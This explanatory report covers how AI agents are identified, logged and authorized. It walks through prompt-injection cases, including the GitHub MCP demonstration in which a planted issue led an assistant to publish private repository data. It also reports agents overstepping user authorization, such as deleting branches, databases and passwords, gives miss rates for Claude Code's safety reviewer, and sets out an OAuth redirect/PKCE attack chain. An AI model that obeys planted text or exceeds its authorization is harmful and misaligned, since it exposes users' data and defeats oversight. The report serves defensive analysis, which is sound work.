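An attacker who takes over an agent has a reason to erase the evidence, and so does an employee who made an expensive mistake. Nian and colleagues rank a log's protection from level 0, where anyone with access can change a record unnoticed, to level 3, where digital signatures let an outsider verify it. At level 1, the log accepts new records but doesn't allow anyone to delete or reorder old ones. Level 2 is a hash chain, in which each record's hash also covers the one before:

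```
h1 = SHA-256(record 1)
h2 = SHA-256(h1, record 2)
h3 = SHA-256(h2, record 3)
```

If someone changes the folder name in record 2, its hash no longer matches `h2`, and the mismatch carries through to `h3`. But an attacker who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate every hash. The company should therefore regularly copy the latest hash to a system the attacker doesn't control. Surapani and colleagues mention public transparency logs for this purpose.

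The protection has to start when the software writes the record. If the company signs its April records in June, the signature shows only that nobody has changed them since June. A signature also can't correct a record that was wrong from the start, such as a session line that names Ana for a save her assistant made.

### The privacy cost of detailed records

A log with full arguments would contain the invoice and might also contain the supplier's bank details, Ana's instructions and passages from her mail. Surapani and colleagues warn that a complete log is itself a valuable target. The log should never contain usable access tokens, since anyone who read it could use them. A token's ID is enough to match records.

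Mishra and Sharad's gateway leaves file contents out of its records, which reduces the risk of exposing private information, but file names and recipients can still be revealing. A colleague who reads that Ana's assistant saved `dismissal-letter-ben.pdf` can guess, without opening the file, that Ben may be dismissed.

The company could store a keyed hash of each file, which lets an auditor with the key check whether a given document is the one the assistant saved. With an ordinary hash, someone could guess a short value, such as an invoice amount, and confirm the guess by hashing it and comparing the results. The company could keep personal details in a separate encrypted store and put only their keyed hashes in the log. It could then delete the details on schedule without breaking the chain.

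After that deletion, however, the auditor may not be able to tell what the agent did. Nian and colleagues say they haven't worked out which privacy methods leave enough detail for an audit. A sensible compromise is to keep fuller records for payments, deletions and external sharing than for routine reads.

### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires logging for AI systems that it classifies as high-risk. Surapani and colleagues identify Article 12 as the main provision and note that other papers often confuse it with Article 13, which covers the information providers give to deployers. Article 12 requires a system to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, so that people can trace what happened. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 14 requires human oversight.

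The high-risk duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the kind of system. The amending law took effect on 27 July 2026.

An assistant that files invoices is unlikely to be high-risk, but one that helps choose job applicants might be, because employment is among the fields the Act lists. The Act exempts some systems in these fields that perform narrow procedural tasks without materially influencing a decision, but it never exempts systems that profile people.

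The Act requires traceability and oversight but doesn't prescribe a technology, so a company could comply without delegated tokens. It would then need another way to tell its agents apart, and a shared API key can't do that.

### When the credential identifies nobody

Some agents reach a service through an anonymous account or a stolen key. The service can record what the agent does but not who runs it. If the agent uses a model hosted by a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic, the vendor's logs link each model call to a customer account, but the vendor can't tell which of its many sessions produced those actions.

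Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a way to connect the two:

1. An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, puts a distinctive code in something the agent will read. Their example is `RMA-7T4Q19` in a support message.
2. It notes when the agent reads the message and asks the vendor to search its logs for that short period.
3. The vendor finds the model call that contains the code, and with it the account.

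Chocron and colleagues report near-perfect detection when the agent's operator isn't trying to hide. An operator who is trying to hide could rewrite incoming text to remove unusual codes. For that case, the researchers use a distinctive combination of features that the agent needs for its work, such as the topic and tone of a phone call. They report that this signal survives rewriting because removing it also makes the agent worse at its task.

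The 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, has been cited as an example of how hard it can be to trace activity to the vendor responsible. Hugging Face detected the attack and began to reconstruct it, while OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its own evaluations. Hugging Face had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic, so the source became clear only when the two investigations connected.

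The method can't find operators who run a model on their own machines, and it relies on the vendor to keep logs and cooperate. It identifies an account, which may belong to a company with hundreds of staff. It also works only while the agent is still reading new material, so an auditor in June couldn't use it to trace a save from April.

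## Why can an authorized call still be the wrong one?

Suppose Ana never notices a line in the supplier's March message that instructs any assistant reading it to share the finance folder with an outside address. Her assistant obeys, using a valid token that permits sharing. The storage company checks the token, finds nothing wrong and shares the folder. The log correctly records Ana, her assistant and the permission.

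The assistant has become a confused deputy, using Ana's authority for a stranger. The term is decades older than language models.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had also given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record usage statistics there. The company's billing records were in the same directory.

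1. A customer named the billing file as the place for the debugging output.
2. The compiler passed that name to the operating system.
3. The operating system saw that the compiler could write in the directory, and allowed it.

The compiler overwrote the billing records. The customer had no right to change them, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permission, which allowed the change. Hardy attributes the error to the compiler having authority from two sources, the customer and its own permission, and no way to specify which one to use for each file.

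Simple repairs didn't work well. Checking for the billing file's name would leave other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would block people with a legitimate reason to write there. Tymshare added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

Hardy preferred capabilities, which both identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of a name, and a customer with no capability for the billing file couldn't give the compiler one.

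### A deputy that can't separate its instructions

Prompt injection puts an agent in the compiler's position, because the assistant acts with Ana's authority but reads text from people who don't have it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains why this is harder to fix than older attacks. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field. Developers can prevent this by sending the command and the data separately, so the database never treats the data as a command. A language model has no such separation, because it predicts the next piece of text from everything in its context. David C therefore calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises developers to limit what it can do rather than wait for a complete fix.

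Hardy's remedy also works only partly for agents. Separate parts of the compiler wrote statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, and the supplier's text may influence the choice. If the assistant already has a capability to share the finance folder for another of Ana's jobs, the planted line can lead the assistant to use it. *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (Rajani, Garg and Rezk) formally relates the problem to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence something that should be trusted.

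Filters that look for planted instructions reduce the risk, but an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Surapani and colleagues argue that the severity of an injection depends on the authority the agent has when it acts on the text, not on how clever the text is. An agent that stores the planted text in its memory may act on it weeks later, in a session with broader permissions.

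### The GitHub demonstration

GitHub hosts software projects in repositories, which can be public or private. Anyone can post an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes how researchers used an issue to take control of an assistant. They used demonstration repositories, so there was no outside victim.

The user had connected Claude Desktop, through GitHub's official MCP server, to a GitHub account with one public repository and several private ones. The researchers posted an issue on the public repository asking for information about the repository's author, and the user then asked the assistant to look at the open issues. The assistant read the planted issue, collected material from the private repositories and put it in a pull request (a proposed change to the project) on the public repository, where anyone could read it.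 The material included the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

Claude Desktop asks for confirmation of each tool call by default. Invariant Labs notes that many users choose "Always Allow" instead.

heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server worked on the user's account, which gave the agent access to private information. The attack used this access rather than a bug in the server's code. In *GitHub MCP Exploited*, Willison calls the combination of private data, malicious instructions and a way to send data out the "lethal trifecta".

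Kalyanasundaram argues that least privilege and single-purpose tokens would have blunted the attack even though the injection succeeded. For this task, the token needed to cover only the public repository:

| Could the hijacked agent… | Token in the demonstration | One repository, read and write | One repository, read only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the planted issue? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read the private repositories? | Yes | No | No |
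| Post a pull request? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Give the user a false summary? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kalyanasundaram is right that a token for one repository would have prevented the theft of private code, because the agent would have had none to publish. But the agent could still have proposed a harmful change under the user's name, and even a read-only agent could have told the user that a serious bug report was spam. If the agent could also read the user's mail, it could have leaked private data from there.

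Defra's *GitHub Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server*, guidance from a UK government department, requires tokens for local servers to be limited to specific repositories. It also warns of instructions hidden in code comments, so even an agent limited to one private repository isn't entirely safe.

Invariant Labs proposes a rule that lets an agent use only one repository per session. Software enforces the rule by comparing the repository and owner in each call with those in earlier calls, so an agent that has read a public repository's issues can't then open a private repository. The user doesn't have to choose the repository in advance, but the rule would block a developer who wants to copy a fix from one project to another. Invariant Labs was promoting software that enforces such rules.

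In December 2025, GitHub (2025) added an optional lockdown mode to its server. On public repositories, this mode hides issues and comments from people who can't change the project's code. It would have blocked the planted issue if its author had no such access, but it also hides genuine bug reports from outsiders, which the user in the demonstration might have wanted to see. GitHub also began removing invisible characters and hidden text by default, but this doesn't help against instructions written in visible text.

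### Harm without an attacker

An agent can misuse valid access even when no one has planted text to mislead it. Anthropic's internal log of such incidents includes one in which its coding agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are versions of a project's code on a shared server. In an example Anthropic adapted from the log, the user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", and it listed the remote branches, selected those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

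Companies outside the laboratories have also lost data to agents. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a Replit agent that destroyed more than 1,200 records in 2025 and a Cursor agent that erased the production database and a backup at the company PocketOS in 2026.

Qu and colleagues built 500 harmless requests to measure how often agents do more than the user authorized. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and one holds the only copy of some production passwords. Three of the four agent products they tested deleted the passwords.

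Claude Code never exceeded the user's authorization in the paired tests when the prompt stated what the user had authorized, but it did in 17.1% of them when the researchers removed only that statement. That percentage and the reported significance test imply 13 failures in about 76 pairs, so the exact rate is uncertain, but the direction of the effect is clear. Removing the statement raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on the models that the products shared.

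The product around the model mattered even more. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. The lowest rates came from OpenHands, which tends to prompt the user before continuing. A company that chooses an agent by its model alone would miss this difference.

*SNARE* (2026) found unauthorized extra actions in 19.51% of 10,000 runs across four agents and five models. Because it searches for scenarios that provoke this behaviour, and Qu and colleagues put a tempting mistake in every scenario, neither study's figure shows how often agents overstep in ordinary work.

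### Permission or judgment?

Overly broad permissions and poor judgment by the agent need different remedies. The permission was too broad if a narrower one would have blocked the harmful call and still let the agent finish the task. Otherwise, the agent's judgment failed.

| Harmful act | Would the narrowest workable permission have stopped it? | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| The GitHub agent reads private repositories | Yes | Permission |
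| The same agent proposes a harmful change in the public repository | No, if its task was to propose fixes | Judgment |
| An agent meets a login error and searches files for another token | Yes, if it couldn't read those files | Permission |
| An agent deletes remote branches | Only if the user meant local ones | Depends on the request |
| Ana's assistant saves February's invoice as March's | No | Judgment |

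The second and fifth rows have the same result, although only one involves an attacker. A permission allows the same calls whether someone has deceived the agent or the agent has made an honest mistake.

The case in the fourth row is difficult because, as with many requests, nobody can work out the narrowest permission until they know what the user meant. The model misjudged the instruction, and the mistake was serious because the model's credential allowed it to delete shared branches.

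A correctly formatted call can also serve the wrong purpose. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a correctly formatted email that contains customer data from a different task. The mail provider can check that the recipient's address is valid and that the agent is allowed to send mail, but neither check would reveal that the data came from another task.

### Binding authority to a purpose

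Several proposals would authorize a task instead of a general ability, so that a service could refuse a call that doesn't serve it.

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol, which Surapani and colleagues review, records in a token what a person authorized and adds a signed entry each time one agent delegates to another. A service can check this chain of entries offline and reject a call that lacks one. The check doesn't prevent prompt injection, because a hijacked agent can attach a genuine chain to a harmful call.

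The service also has to compare the call with the task. Ordinary software can do this if the token contains fields such as "save" and "finance folder", as a transaction token can, but those fields are just a narrow permission. If the token contains Ana's sentence instead, something has to interpret it.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, uses signed mandates to define what an agent may buy. A buyer who is present signs a mandate for a particular cart, including its goods and price. If she will be away, she signs conditions in advance, such as a product type and a maximum price, and the agent may make purchases that meet them.

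Suppose Ana signs a mandate for an office printer at up to €300. A payment of €400 would fail the check. But if someone plants text on a shop's page that leads the agent to buy a poor printer for €299, the purchase still meets her conditions. She could prevent this by signing for the exact printer, but then she would have to be there to review it.

**Checks on each call.** PAuth, the system by Sharma and colleagues in which each server works out the calls it expects from the user's signed request, goes further than a spending limit. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of a Citi credit card balance from a Chase account if the balance is over $1,000. Citi returns a signed balance of $1,200. Chase then does the following:

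```
check Citi's signature on the balance     valid
check the condition       1200 > 1000     true
calculate the payment     1200 / 4        300

agent asks to pay $300 to the Citi card   allowed
agent asks to pay $301 to the Citi card   Chase asks the user
agent asks to pay $300 to John            Chase asks the user
```

A $500 limit would have allowed the first two payments and, unless it also fixed the recipient, the third.

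PAuth needs clear wording and a careful user, and each server's model must also translate the task correctly. Sharma and colleagues argue that translation errors would mostly cause extra questions rather than wrongly allowed calls, because a server asks the user about any unexpected call.

Claude Code's auto mode relies instead on its two-pass review. Anthropic's results for each stage show the price of fewer interruptions:

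| | Ordinary calls blocked | Real overreaching calls missed | Simulated data thefts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick first pass only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both passes | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

If these rates held for an assistant that makes 200 calls a day, the first pass alone would wrongly block 17 of them and the full system about one. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce these wrongful blocks. That may be a reasonable tradeoff for code that a developer can restore, but it's a poor one for payments.

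Anthropic also tried a reviewer that saw only the agent's calls, not the user's messages. It missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things users had plainly asked for. Evidently, the reviewer can't distinguish a wanted deletion from an unwanted one without seeing the user's request.

The user's request can get lost when one agent delegates to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction where the user's message would normally be, so an unauthorized task looks authorized. Anthropic therefore checks the task at the handoff, while the user's message is still available for comparison.

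Tests of such reviewers should include permitted calls that look dangerous. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) introduces a benchmark that includes them. Each scenario in its language track varies only the evidence of authorization, such as whether a grant is active or who issued it, while the request, policy and operation stay the same. A reviewer would fail the permitted cases if it blocked every deletion, and the forbidden ones if it trusted anything resembling an approval.

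### When the request is vague or the plan changes

All these methods need a clear request to compare with the call. If Ana writes "sort out the supplier's invoices", she might mean that the assistant should rename them, pay them or delete duplicates. Depending on how strict the reviewer is, it will either interrupt her or guess what she meant.

Anthropic tells its reviewer to treat anything the agent chooses on its own as unauthorized, and to treat "can we fix this?" as a question rather than an instruction. But *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the reviewer may allow risky actions when the user's intent is ambiguous.

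PAuth prompts the user when it can't predict a value. Suppose Ana wants her bank balance sent to the third address in a contacts file. The mail server can't derive that address from her sentence, so it would prompt her before sending anything. The assistant can instead look up the address first, add it to the task, highlight it and ask her to sign the new version. Either way, Ana has to check the address.

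A legitimate change of plan is harder to handle than a vague request, because the reason for it often comes from someone other than the user. Suppose the supplier's message reads, "The attached invoice has an error. Please use the corrected one at this link." Ana would probably want the corrected invoice, but a fraudster could send the same message to get her to pay into a different account.

CaMeL tracks data and, as Surapani and colleagues describe, also takes the plan only from the user's request. Text the agent reads later therefore can't change what the agent does. This blocks the fraudster but also keeps the assistant from following the supplier's correction.

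David C cites a simpler rule that gives a model only the privileges of the party whose text it is processing. Applied strictly, this rule would block Ana's original task, because the supplier has no right to save files in her finance folder. Surapani and colleagues would instead require new authorization for any write that follows an untrusted read. That works for Ana's single invoice, but an assistant that files fifty invoices a day would need fifty approvals, unless a policy could grant some of them automatically.

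A workable compromise is to let outside text fill in details within limits Ana has already set, but not let it add an action or a destination. The assistant could use the supplier's invoice number in the file name without asking, but it would need her approval to follow the link or change the bank account. The approval page should show her where the detail came from, because she may trust a supplier's file name and still want to phone the supplier about new bank details.

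Standards bodies are still working on this problem. In a February 2026 NIST concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict. They also asked how an agent might convey the intent of its actions, though a hijacked agent could misstate it.

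### What authentication can establish

With good tokens and honest issuers, a service can establish which agent called, for whom it acted and within what limits, but not whether anyone intended the call. In the GitHub demonstration, the private data would still have become public even if a token had accurately named both the user and the assistant. Similarly, Mishra and Sharad say that their logging system attributes an injected action to the delegation under which it ran but doesn't verify that anyone intended the action.

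A signature on the task is better evidence of what Ana wants, because it can show that her key signed particular words. She may still have misunderstood them, or the file in the finance folder may not be the invoice she had in mind. Only Ana can confirm that, and she may not know until she opens the file. Her assistant should save the invoice as a new file and leave any older version in place, so she can correct a mistake that passed every check.

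## Do standard patterns aid oversight more than bespoke credential handling?

Many servers never request a credential, so Ana's assistant can't use one to identify itself to them. In *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used two internet-scanning services, FOFA and Shodan, to find 28,715 addresses that looked like MCP servers. They sent each one an MCP opening message and kept the 7,973 that answered correctly. Two researchers then checked 100 of these by hand and found only one that wasn't an MCP server.

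| What the server asks for | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| A static token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

Among the servers that ask for a credential, OAuth is only slightly ahead of static secrets, at 51% to 49%.

Zhou and colleagues examined a random selection of the servers without authentication and found that most were tests or demonstrations with no apparent sensitive data. One, however, was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

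### Why do the published figures differ so much?

Two other surveys report much lower OAuth use. *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025) found that 8.5% of open-source servers used OAuth, while 53% used static secrets. *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) tested 414 servers in July 2026 and reported that 91.8% lacked OAuth.

| | Zhou and colleagues | Skverer | Padilla |
|---|---|---|---|
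| Servers covered | Live remote servers listed by two scanning services | Open-source projects on GitHub, mostly popular ones | Live remote servers from eleven sources that were open enough to test |
| Evidence | The server's responses | A language model's reading of each project's README file | The server's responses |
| Credential measured | The one a client presents to the server | The one the server needs for its work | The one a client presents to the server |
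| Share with OAuth | 30.45% | 8.5% | 8.2% |

The two low figures are close by coincidence. Skverer mostly measured how a server connects to the service behind it. For example, a file server on Ana's laptop might need an API key for the storage company, with instructions in its README for where to put the key. Skverer would count that server as using a static secret, even though it has no reason to require an OAuth token from Ana's assistant.

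Skverer's model couldn't identify the credential type for 26.4% of servers. If all of those used OAuth, OAuth's share would be 34.9% instead of 8.5%. The "5,200 servers" in the title are the projects Skverer downloaded, about 30% of which were not real MCP servers. Skverer works for Astrix, which sells credential security and, alongside the survey, released a tool for hiding static secrets.

Padilla's selection of servers probably explains much of the gap with Zhou and colleagues. Padilla left out servers that answered the opening message with an authentication error, which is how a server that follows MCP's OAuth rules should answer a client with no token. To see the effect, take 100 servers in roughly the proportions that Zhou and colleagues found:

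```
                    all servers    still there after the refusals
no authentication       40                    40
OAuth                   30                     4
static secret           30                    20
total                  100                    64

without OAuth        70 / 100 = 70%        60 / 64 = 94%
```

The refusals in this example are invented, but they show how the same population can produce both results. Padilla acknowledges that the excluded servers may differ from the tested ones and that the size of this bias is unknown.

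A server without OAuth may still require an API key. In Padilla's scan of 21 July, 106 of 464 confirmed servers (23%) let callers use their tools without a credential. The paper's discussion nonetheless describes the 91.8% without OAuth as "unauthenticated".

The figures from Zhou and colleagues are the best of the three for a reviewer who wants to know what remote servers require of agents. But they leave out servers on private networks and may miss those behind firewalls, where many companies keep their important systems. They also count an abandoned test server and a busy commercial one equally, so they can't show what share of agents' calls use OAuth.

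### What happened when researchers tested OAuth servers?

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether servers that use OAuth implement it properly. They needed servers that would register a new client automatically, and 1,118 of the 2,428 advertised this. After removing duplicates, servers that turned out to need no authentication, and servers they couldn't test, they had 119 left.

Researchers connected an ordinary MCP client, recorded its messages, and changed them to see what each server would accept. For example, they tried to register a client whose redirect address belonged to an attacker, removed the PKCE challenge from an approval request, and redeemed the same authorization code twice. A researcher confirmed each flaw by hand.

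Every server had at least one:

| Flaw | Servers | Share of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Registers an unknown client with any redirect address | 114 | 95.8% |
| Accepts a request with PKCE missing or weakened | 81 | 68.1% |
| Doesn't show on the approval page where the code will go | 72 | 60.5% |
| Sends the code to an address the client never registered | 28 | 23.5% |
| Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 | 10.1% |
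| Requires PKCE from the client but doesn't use it with the service behind the server | 12 | 10.1% |
| Lets an attacker alter a return address stored in `state` | 7 | 5.9% |
| Accepts a code that a client has already used | 6 | 5.0% |
| Uses a missing or predictable `state` | 3 | 2.5% |

The paper gives a total of 325 flaws, although these rows add up to 335. The difference is too small to affect the result.

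An attacker can use several of these flaws together. One server, which let AI tools edit documents in a shared workspace, had two of them:

1. An attacker takes an ordinary approval link, replaces the redirect address with their own and deletes the PKCE challenge.
2. The victim follows the link to the genuine login page and approves the request.
3. The server sends the code to the attacker, who can redeem it without a verifier because the server never stored a challenge.

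The attacker then has a token for the victim's documents. A strict check of the redirect address would have stopped this attack, but requiring PKCE alone would not have, because the attacker wrote the link and could have included a challenge made from their own verifier. Zhou and colleagues confirmed the weaknesses on the live server but tried complete attacks only in controlled environments.

The claim that every server had a flaw depends heavily on the table's first row. Open registration is meant to let a server accept unknown clients, so the server has little basis for rejecting an address that such a client supplies. An attacker still has to persuade somebody to follow a link and approve the request. But the result would be poor even without the registration flaws, because at least 102 servers (85.7%) had a problem with PKCE or the approval page.

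These percentages don't describe OAuth servers in general. All 119 had open registration, which fewer than half of the OAuth servers in the survey advertised. The researchers also had to exclude 316 servers with strict company access controls, and those may well be better protected.

The results also don't show that OAuth is less safe than a bespoke system, because Zhou and colleagues tested no bespoke systems. Their 100% figure shouldn't be compared with the 46.4% of servers that Huang and colleagues classified as vulnerable in their study of caller confusion, because the two teams looked for different flaws in different servers. A server could easily have both kinds of flaw.

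OAuth services had similar problems before MCP existed. In 2022, Philippaerts, Preuveneers and Joosen tested 100 OAuth providers with a tool called OAuch. According to Zhou and colleagues, 97 providers left at least one known threat unaddressed, and attempts to weaken PKCE succeeded at 43% of those that supported it. The MCP figure of 68.1% is higher, but it is a share of all servers tested, including any that didn't support PKCE, so it isn't clear that MCP developers do worse than other developers.

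### The case for a shared pattern

Suppose an auditor has to review the agents at Ana's company, which use 30 services. If each service handles credentials in its own way and takes four hours to understand, the review takes 120 hours. If all 30 use OAuth, the auditor might spend ten hours learning it and one hour on each service's scopes, for a total of 40 hours.

These times are invented, but they show how a standard can save an auditor time. The auditor learns the common procedure once but still has to look up what `files:write` allows on each service. The saving also depends on the number of services. With only three, the same assumptions give 12 hours for the bespoke systems and 13 for OAuth.

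An older argument for standard patterns is that more people examine them. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder set out principles for secure design that engineers still use. One of them, open design, is that security should depend on secret keys, not a secret mechanism, so that many people can examine the mechanism without weakening it. Researchers have examined OAuth this way for years. Zhou and colleagues cite mathematical analyses that proved some of its security properties and found previously unknown attacks. A company can publish a bespoke design too, but few outsiders have a reason to study a system that only one product uses.

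**Automated tests.** The study of the 119 servers is evidence for standards. The researchers could adapt an existing OAuth scanner and run the same tests on servers from many developers because OAuth defines a standard message sequence and parameter names. Manual checks later found only one flaw that the software had missed, and it missed that one because the server used a non-standard parameter name.

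A company could run such tests every week on the servers its agents use. For a bespoke system, somebody would first have to learn how it works and write new tests, which would be useless for the next system. But the software isn't reliable enough to use alone. Of its 379 alerts, 54 were false, mostly because it stopped following a chain of redirects before it reached the server's check.

**Listing and revoking.** A standard can also give a company one place to find its agents and remove their access. Kalyanasundaram proposes the System for Cross-domain Identity Management (SCIM), which many companies already use to create and remove staff accounts across applications. SCIM records can have extra fields, so a record for an agent could include its owner, its model version and how far the company trusts it. If Ana's manager leaves, an administrator could look for the agents that person was responsible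 for:

```
GET /Agents?filter=owner eq "manager@company.example"

invoice-assistant    active    files.example, mail.example
filing-agent         active    files.example
```

The administrator could then give both agents a new owner or disable them. Kalyanasundaram also proposes that when the company retires an agent, the system should remove that agent's sub-agents and delegations so that they aren't left without an owner.

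With 30 bespoke systems, the administrator would need 30 searches, and some systems might not record an owner. But Booth and colleagues point out that SCIM manages records and doesn't check access. A service that doesn't support SCIM won't receive the change, and a token the agent already holds may work until it expires. The list also needs constant updating. In Padilla's scans, 193 of 464 servers had disappeared three days later.

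Kalyanasundaram calls the existing standards "battle-tested", and the OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (2026) mentions the foundation's nearly two decades of work on identity standards. Kalyanasundaram works for an identity vendor and the foundation publishes standards, so both have an interest in whether developers use them. The OAuch results show that long experience with a specification doesn't ensure that developers implement it correctly.

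That is a good reason for most developers not to build the OAuth procedure themselves. In March 2025, an MCP revision let servers hand authentication over to established identity providers. Kalyanasundaram reads this as an admission that building a separate OAuth system into every server was unworkable. A company whose file server uses a well-tested login service benefits from other customers' bug reports, while one that writes its own OAuth code from the specification may repeat old mistakes.

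### The case against

Some critics say OAuth was made for a different kind of software. Kalyanasundaram, who favours extending it, explains that authorization for people assumes somebody is present to consent, while authorization for ordinary programs assumes they behave predictably. An agent may satisfy neither assumption.

OAuth can work when the user is absent, because a program can get a token for its own permissions or the authorization server can contact the user's phone. Unpredictable behaviour is the harder problem. If a payroll program uses the `files:write` scope every Friday to save the same report, an administrator who knows the program can predict how it will use that scope. But Ana's assistant might use the same scope to save an invoice on Monday and overwrite a contract on Tuesday.

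This objection is correct about scopes, but it doesn't favour bespoke credentials. An API key gives the storage company no better idea of what the assistant will do next, and often lets the assistant do more. In either kind of system, a company can address the problem by narrowing the permission and adding a check when the agent makes the call.

#### False reassurance

If a company asked its suppliers whether their servers use OAuth, the supplier of any of the 119 servers in the study could truthfully say yes. A reviewer who stopped at that answer would know less than one who found an API key, recognised the risk and investigated further.

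Even a server that passed every test in the study could be hard to oversee. None of the nine flaws concerns how broad a permission is, what a log contains or whether a token identifies the agent. The server could protect the authorization code and still give the assistant access to all of Ana's files and record every action under her name.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by two of the agency's identity specialists, strongly recommends existing standards but warns that moving to modern authorization "doesn't automatically solve the problem" of overly broad access. In a better questionnaire, Ana's company would ask for the results of a recent security test, a decoded token and the log entry for a sample call. It could then check whether the token names both Ana and the assistant, and whether it allows access to more than the finance folder.

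#### Shared flaws

If many services use the same design, they may all fail in the same way. Suppose 100 services write their own login code, each with a 10% chance of a serious flaw. On average, ten are vulnerable, and an attacker has to find a separate flaw in each. If all 100 instead use one well-reviewed library with a 2% chance of a serious flaw, the average falls to two, but there is a 2% chance that all 100 are vulnerable at once.

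The shared library is better for a company that cares about its own service, because its risk falls from 10% to 2%. A regulator worried about an industry-wide failure may disagree. Repairs can be shared too, but they only help operators who install them.

Open registration, for example, was convenient and common software supported it, so 114 servers had the same weakness. Zhou and colleagues obtained nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for this flaw. MCP has since deprecated this form of registration in favour of Client ID Metadata Documents, but each operator must still make the change.

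#### A small system that one person can read

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommended economy of mechanism, which means keeping a design as small and simple as possible. OAuth for MCP isn't small, since a developer has to combine ten specifications. Leaving out one check, on the redirect address, was enough to expose the shared workspace.

Suppose Ana's company has one agent and one internal file store. A programmer could write a gateway short enough for an auditor to read in an afternoon. It would accept requests only from that agent, allow it only to create files in the finance folder, and log each call with the name of the person who asked. None of the nine flaws could arise, because the gateway would have no approval links, redirect addresses or authorization codes.

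This is the best case for a bespoke system, and OAuth might well make oversight worse here. The gateway could still have faults, such as trusting a user's name that the agent supplies. It also becomes less attractive as the company grows. By the time the company has 20 agents and its suppliers want to connect, the short program will have acquired exceptions, and its author may have left.

The company can also combine the two approaches by using standard tokens to identify callers and its own rules to decide what they may do. NIST's post mentions AuthZEN, a specification for how a service queries a separate system about whether to allow a request. With AuthZEN, the file server and the mail server could send their queries to the same decision system in the same format, even though the finance department's rules are unique to the company. An auditor would still have to read those rules, but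 could find them in one place.

### Would new protocols do better?

Supporters of a fresh start usually want a different standard rather than credentials that each company invents for itself, because they think the existing standards are based on the wrong assumptions.

A reader from Hushmesh, which works on such an alternative, argued in reply to NIST's post that a supplier that accepts a token from Ana's company also relies on that company's administrators, servers, key storage and internal policies, none of which it can inspect. If the assistant calls an agent at another company, which calls a third, the supplier relies on all of them. The reader therefore wants cryptographic identifiers that link the agent, its authority, the people responsible and the systems it runs on, so that a supplier can check each link itself.

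The weakness is real, but cryptography can't verify everything on the list. For instance, no signature can prove that an administrator had good reason to grant a permission.

Decentralised identifiers (DIDs) are the most developed alternative. Anyone can look up a DID to find its owner's public key, without a prior relationship with the owner. Kalyanasundaram recommends DIDs for agents that cross organisational boundaries. When Ana's assistant presents the supplier with a verifiable credential from her company, the supplier can use the company's DID to find the key needed to check the credential's signature. The supplier then checks that a trust registry, a shared list of acceptable issuers, includes Ana's company.

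Neither company has to configure its login system for the other. With separate agreements between every pair, 100 companies would need 4,950 agreements, whereas a shared registry needs 100 entries. The method is also more private, because no login provider sees each transaction.

Others would keep existing systems and add DIDs to them. astral100's public comment to NIST, *Re* (2026), accepts OAuth and SPIFFE inside companies and recommends DIDs for agents on open networks. SpruceID argues in *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026) that an agent needs capabilities as well as an identity, and that OAuth delegation adds friction to each interaction. SpruceID builds software for digital credentials, so it would benefit if NIST agreed.

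The open problems Kalyanasundaram lists include three difficult ones. Somebody has to decide which companies belong in the registry and which to remove. If an attacker takes over the assistant, the supplier has to learn that the credential is no longer valid, even though the design was meant to avoid contacting the issuer each time. Somebody also has to guard the assistant's signing key.

However, DIDs and verifiable credentials are standards too. The World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes web standards, approved DIDs in 2022 and the current version of verifiable credentials in May 2025. EU law also requires member states to offer citizens a digital wallet for such credentials. Reviewers could therefore learn one scheme and test it, as they can with OAuth. But fewer business services accept these credentials than OAuth today, so Ana's company would probably have to run both systems.

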